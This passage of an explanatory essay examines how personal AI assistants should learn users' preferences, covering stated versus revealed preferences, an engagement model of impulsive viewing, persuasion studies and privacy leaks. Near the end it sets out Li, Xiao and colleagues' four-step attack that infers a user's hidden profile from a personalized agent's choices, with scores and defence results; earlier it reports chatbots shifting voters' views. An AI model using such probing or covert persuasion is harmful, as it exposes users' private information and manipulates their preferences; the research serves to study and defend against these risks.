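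Retraining has its own problems, and Branwen acknowledges several. Models often use a fact less well when they learned it through further training than when it is in the prompt. He thinks this happens because the model memorises each fact in one form and can't recall it when asked in a different way. He suggests having the model rewrite and comment on the person's records before training on them, so that each fact appears in many forms. He also says it is difficult to make a model unlearn something. A flat-hunter who no longer cares about being near the hospital can delete a note of that preference, but can't easily remove it from a model's parameters.

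The disagreement partly depends on what the model is for. To write an essay that Branwen would sign, an assistant needs his style, his knowledge and his judgement about thousands of small points, but to choose between flats A and B it needs only one trade-off rate. It can get that rate right without sounding like the flat-hunter. Branwen's experience with prose is therefore weak evidence that prompts can't convey a trade-off rate.

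Imitation may even be the wrong aim for choices, because a model that predicted the flat-hunter's picks exactly would also copy their misjudgement of the train journey. Branwen wants the model to do what the person would do, only better, but choices alone don't show which were mistakes. His plan to keep asking questions could help if the questions are about how past choices turned out.

In the summer of 2026 he was working on a first prototype, which would train a model on about a gigabyte of his own text. He planned to test how well the model predicted his recent comments, which he had kept out of the training data. He also planned to give it a one-sentence topic, such as why pay toilets are not a public good, and see whether it returned an essay he could publish unchanged.

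The first of these tests would give better evidence about the argument if he also ran a frozen model on the same comments, with a carefully checked description of him in its prompt. Very few people could supply a gigabyte of their own writing, so it would also help to repeat the comparison with the few hundred messages and handful of big decisions that an ordinary flat-hunter could supply.

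## When words and behaviour disagree

Marta tells her assistant that sleep comes first, but most nights she watches videos until two in the morning. A model that imitated her perfectly would do both. An assistant meant to help her has to choose between suggesting another video at midnight and reminding her to go to bed.

### Two arguments about the late videos

The argument for trusting what she does runs like this:

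1. People's reports of their own priorities are unreliable.
2. Saying something costs nothing, while doing something costs whatever the person gives up for it.
3. People do what they want most.
4. So Marta wants videos more than sleep, whatever she says.

The first premise is too general, since people who had just chosen between many homes described their own weightings well. Marta also knows that she stays up, so she isn't misreporting her behaviour.

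The second premise is true of the whole night but not of each decision. Marta makes about 45 separate choices between a four-minute video and four minutes of sleep, rather than one choice between three hours of each, and she loses almost nothing each time.

The third premise is the weakest. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. Suppose a good night's sleep is worth 10 to Marta and an evening of videos is worth 6, but she counts anything in the future at half its value. At noon, both are in the future, so sleep counts as 5 and videos as 3. At midnight, the videos are immediate and count as 6, while the benefit of sleep comes tomorrow and still counts as 5. She is sincere when she says sleep comes first, and she also wants the videos at midnight. Her viewing history can't show which preference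 is the mistake, because separating values from errors takes assumptions that behaviour doesn't supply.

The argument for trusting her words is that she was thinking about her life as a whole when she said them. On this view, a considered judgement is a better guide to what she wants than a reaction at midnight, and an assistant should serve what she wants on reflection.

But people don't always think before they state a priority. Marta may have said that sleep comes first because she had just read an article about it. If she has small children, the hours after eleven may be her only time to herself, and on reflection she might defend staying up.

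A considered judgement can also be worse than the behaviour that contradicts it. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but finds he can't. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck acts for good moral reasons without recognising them as such.

So neither words nor behaviour should always take priority. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) favour models of human decision-making that give more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer. An assistant could weigh statements in the same way. If Marta thought for a month before turning down a job because it started at six, her decision is better evidence of how she values sleep than a passing remark or a night of watching videos.

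### Wanting to be moved by a want

In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting that desire to move you to act. Marta's desire for another video is a *first-order desire*. A *second-order desire* is a desire about her desires, such as wishing the videos tempted her less.

Some second-order desires have nothing to do with action. *Frankfurt's Theory*, from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, gives Frankfurt's example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and wants to know what a craving feels like. She wants to desire the drug, but she doesn't want to take it. Frankfurt used the term *second-order volition* for wanting a particular desire to determine what you do.

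He contrasted an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but wants not to act on that desire, with a "wanton", who has no preference about which of their desires they act on. According to notes on the paper from Pomona College, he wrote that the unwilling addict can meaningfully say that "a force other than his own" moves him. Marta's viewing history would look the same whether she is like the unwilling addict or the wanton. If she is like the unwilling addict, staying up doesn't refute her claim that sleep comes first.

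Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order volitions are only more desires, so it is unclear why they should have special authority. Frankfurt answered that a person can identify decisively with a desire, which settles where they stand. Critics doubt that this explains the authority, since people can identify wholeheartedly with a desire that someone else has imposed on them.

An assistant can use the distinction without settling this dispute, because a second-order volition indicates what help the person would welcome. Behaviour can also show such a volition. If Marta installs an app at noon that blocks videos after eleven, she is acting on her wish to follow her desire for sleep rather than her desire to keep watching. Kanwal and Tran mention economic models that include such choices about which options to have later. An assistant that looked only at what Marta watched would miss the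 blocker, which is better evidence of what she wants help with.

### Stating a priority as a commitment

Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), argues that people often answer questions about their own minds by making up their minds. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you look at the sky, not inside yourself. Similarly, Marta can answer the question "Does sleep come first for you?" by considering whether it should. If she says yes, she commits herself to putting sleep first. Moran calls such an answer an *avowal* and distinguishes it from a report, in which a person describes themselves as an observer might.

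In an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a gambler has resolved to stop. Back at the gaming table, he can treat his resolution as a fact about his psychology and ask how likely it is to hold. His record gives him reason to doubt that it will. But he also has to decide whether to gamble tonight, and predicting what he will do doesn't settle that decision.

Marta's statement is false if it is a report about her usual nights, but if it is a commitment, staying up breaks it without making it a false description. An assistant needs to know about the commitment and have a realistic forecast of what she will do. When booking a train for the next morning, it should allow for the chance that she will be up until two. When deciding whether to start the next video automatically, it should follow her commitment.

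If Marta breaks her commitment every night for a year, the assistant still has reason to ask what is going wrong. She may no longer mean it, or she may still mean it but need a different kind of help. The assistant could ask her at lunch rather than at midnight, when the next video may sway her answer.

### What a record of the past leaves out

Some instructions contain information that past behaviour could not have revealed. If Marta decides on Sunday to start going to bed at eleven, her history shows only the habit she is trying to end. A system that waited for her behaviour to confirm the change would keep suggesting videos during the week when she most needed it to stop.

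She can also make an exception. "Not tonight, I want to watch the final" changes one evening and leaves the rule in place. Without those words, the assistant might conclude from the late night that she had given up on the rule. And she can say what she wants in a situation that has never come up, such as how to handle her morning meetings after her baby is born. Her answer is partly a guess, since she has never lived with a newborn, but her old calendar contains no evidence about what she will want then.

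Suppose Marta tells the assistant, "Do not read my sister's messages." She reads those messages herself every day, often replies within minutes, and has arranged several trips through them. Her behaviour suggests that the messages are important and useful, but it can't show that she wants the assistant to stay out of them, because the restriction applies to what the assistant does, and she has never been in its position.

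Marta has withdrawn permission to read the messages, so the assistant shouldn't treat her prohibition as evidence of how much she values her sister's privacy, the way the earlier calculation treated "keep it cheap" as evidence of her priorities. Even if the assistant is 95% confident that a message contains a flight time she needs, and concludes that reading it would do more good than harm, it still doesn't have her permission. It can ask her for the flight time instead.

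Prohibitions still need interpretation. It may be unclear whether this one covers a group conversation that includes the sister, in which case the assistant should ask before opening the conversation. But it should still follow the prohibition in the cases it clearly covers.

### When watching more is worth less

Video platforms have more reason than most assistants to rely on behaviour because they have so much data on it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show mathematically how relying on behaviour can go wrong even if a platform cares only about its users' happiness. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

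In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. If a video appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the considered side decides whether to stay. The model uses four numbers:

- *v* is the average value of a video to the considered side while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what the user could be doing instead, such as sleeping.
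- *q* is the chance, after each video, that the considered side is still interested.
- *p* is the chance that a video hooks the impulsive side. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

If the user visits the platform at all, the averages for one session are:

videos watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the videos the user gets something from. The second covers the time the user keeps watching on impulse after they would, on reflection, have stopped.

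Suppose a video is worth 3 to Marta, the sleep she loses by watching it is worth 1, and *q* is 0.5. She wants two videos on average, and each leaves her better off by 2, so she would gain 4 if impulse played no part. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its videos more moreish.

| Chance that a video hooks her | Videos watched | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
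| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

From the first row to the fourth, her viewing time triples and her benefit disappears. A platform that measured only viewing time would count every step as an improvement until she suddenly stopped using it.

Now suppose the platform makes its videos interesting for longer, so that *q* rises to 0.8 and *p* stays at 0. Marta again watches five videos, as she did when *p* was 0.75, but her benefit is 10 instead of 1. The average session length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't tell from that number which change it has made.

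Viewing time can mislead even when Marta isn't watching on impulse. If she needs five thin videos worth 1.5 each to learn a repair, instead of two good ones worth 3 each, she watches more but her net gain is 2.5 instead of 4.

The platform can estimate *p* by asking her how many videos she meant to watch. If she says two and the platform knows she watched five, the extra three equal *p* / (1 − *p*) in the formula, so *p* is 0.75. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest such surveys, and point out that a platform needs far fewer answers to learn what sort of content it has than to choose every video.

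In this model, helping Marta stop when she has had enough would be better for her than blocking the platform altogether. At a *p* of 0.75, she still gains 1 from a session, so blocking the platform would make her slightly worse off. Helping her stop would bring her benefit back to 4.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the user's considered side holds their real preferences, so their model can't be used to prove it. They also don't test any real users. If the late videos are Marta's only time to herself, the model describes her badly, and the three extra videos may be worth more to her than she admits. But the model does show that people who do more of something aren't necessarily getting more of what they want.

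### Whether preferences are the right target

Many researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, treat satisfying people's preferences as the goal. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a 2026 review of 94 papers in the field, found that most of them don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are an inadequate target. For an assistant that helps one person over a long period, their argument goes roughly as follows:

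1. People construct their preferences from values and reasons. A bare preference for one option over another leaves out the reason, so it is a poor guide to new options.
2. Preferences differ between contexts and change over time. Some changes come from learning, but others come from drift, from deliberate choice, or from adapting to oppressive or addictive surroundings.
3. When a person's preferences conflict, the preferences themselves don't determine which ones an assistant should serve.
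4. So an assistant needs some further standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant, with the person's preferences as something it has to learn about in order to meet that ideal.

On their account, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what the person wants and doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice. It recognises that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, which is another reason to leave the sister's messages alone.

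A defender of preferences can reply that an AI system should aim to satisfy *informed* preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more and thought harder. This handles Marta's case fairly well if, on reflection, she would choose sleep. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept it as a partial solution, but object that some changes in preference don't make a person better informed. Someone who takes up painting and comes to care less about money has not necessarily discovered a mistake, so the informed-preference standard doesn't settle whether to serve the old preferences or the new ones.

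Somebody still has to decide what the ideal of a good assistant requires. If Marta asks for another video at one in the morning, respecting her values might mean refusing, which many people would find intolerable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the details for society to work out. A reasonable rule would be to remind her once and then play the video, unless she has asked the assistant in advance to refuse.

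Their argument matters less for the flat-hunter. They accept that in narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people are usually willing to trade one value against another, so a single score can represent what someone wants. Such a score would be much less useful for deciding whether Marta should have her evenings to herself.

### Assistants that change what they measure

An assistant that tries to learn a person's preferences may also change them. The experiments with bets suggested that asking a question can change a preference, and acting on a preference can change it too. In the research Kanwal and Tran review, people often come to like an option more after choosing it, mainly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

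Suppose an assistant guesses, on thin evidence, that Marta likes crime documentaries. It recommends them, she watches several, and after a month she has come to like them. The guess is now correct, but partly because the assistant acted on it. Comparing the assistant's predictions with her choices would not reveal this, so its designers would need a randomised test like the one for anchoring.

Experiments show that conversations with AI systems can shift what people favour. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had voters talk to a chatbot that argued for one candidate. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

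Those chatbots were meant to persuade, and the experiments measured political attitudes, so they don't show how far an ordinary assistant changes what someone will give up for sleep or quiet. An earlier experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) is closer to everyday use. People wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society, some with a writing assistant that the researchers set up to favour one side. Those who used the assistant were more likely to argue for that side, and a survey afterwards showed that their own views had moved towards it.

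Influence of this kind can be welcome. Someone who asks an assistant to help them learn to enjoy opera wants their taste to change. Kanwal and Tran therefore want designers to govern how AI systems influence preferences over time, so that people endorse the changes on reflection and are not manipulated. They offer a framework rather than a tested method, and whoever governs the influence would have considerable power over users.

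The same worry arises about AI advisers designed to help people become who they aspire to be. Queloz objects that the powerful could use such advisers to manipulate people. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) replies that his design should rule out third-party interference if developers honour it. That condition demands a lot of a company that runs the adviser and also earns money from what its users do.

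### What an assistant's choices give away

An assistant can also reveal to other people what it has inferred. Suppose a colleague asks Marta's assistant for a meeting at 8:30, and it offers 10:30. The colleague asks for a phone call at 8:00 on another day, then a breakfast, and the assistant offers a later time each time. It has never mentioned her sleep, but the colleague can now guess that she isn't up early.

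Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, automated this kind of guessing. Their attacker is someone the assistant is supposed to deal with, such as a collaborator or a service provider. The attacker can't see the person's account or the assistant's memory and may send only ordinary requests. The method has four steps:

1. Make a request that leaves something open, such as asking for a restaurant without mentioning diet.
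2. Look for a choice that the request doesn't explain. If the assistant recommends vegetarian restaurants, the person may be vegetarian.
3. Repeat the request, then try a different task that would test the same guess, such as arranging catering.
4. Keep the guess only if the later choices support it and none contradicts it.

The researchers tested this on almost 49,000 combinations of a task and a memory system, with up to 16 follow-up requests for each. They scored the guesses from 0 to 1, crediting information recovered from the assistant and penalizing wrong claims. Their method scored 0.619, and the best of seven existing attacks scored 0.100. Much of the improvement came from choosing follow-ups based on earlier answers. On a smaller set of cases, the full method scored 0.651, while a fixed sequence of about as many requests scored 0.281.

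The researchers also tried commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, with a limit of three requests. The average score was 0.500, against 0.180 for the best rival. This test used only 20 pieces of information per service, all from invented users, and the researchers first confirmed that the service had retained each one. The scores therefore measure how easily retained information can leak, not how much of a real person's profile an attacker would obtain.

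The attack never reads the profile, so hiding it doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues tested two defences that check each answer separately. After 16 follow-ups, the attack still recovered about 65% as much as it did with no defence in one case, and about 90% in the other. A stronger defence compares each choice with the one the assistant would have made without knowing the person, and withholds choices that reveal too much. The most revealing choices are often the ones that make personalisation useful, and while this defence reduced the average score to 0.187, the assistant also did its tasks less well.

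Such a leak could cost the flat-hunter money. Suppose the assistant negotiates with a letting agent and keeps accepting higher rents for shorter commutes. The agent may work out that this client would pay up to 240 euros more for flat B than for flat A, and raise the difference from 200 euros to 230. Telling the assistant not to disclose the client's limit would not prevent this if the assistant only avoided stating the limit in writing. The assistant would also have to turn down some offers that the client would have accepted, or ask the client before each reply that might reveal the limit.
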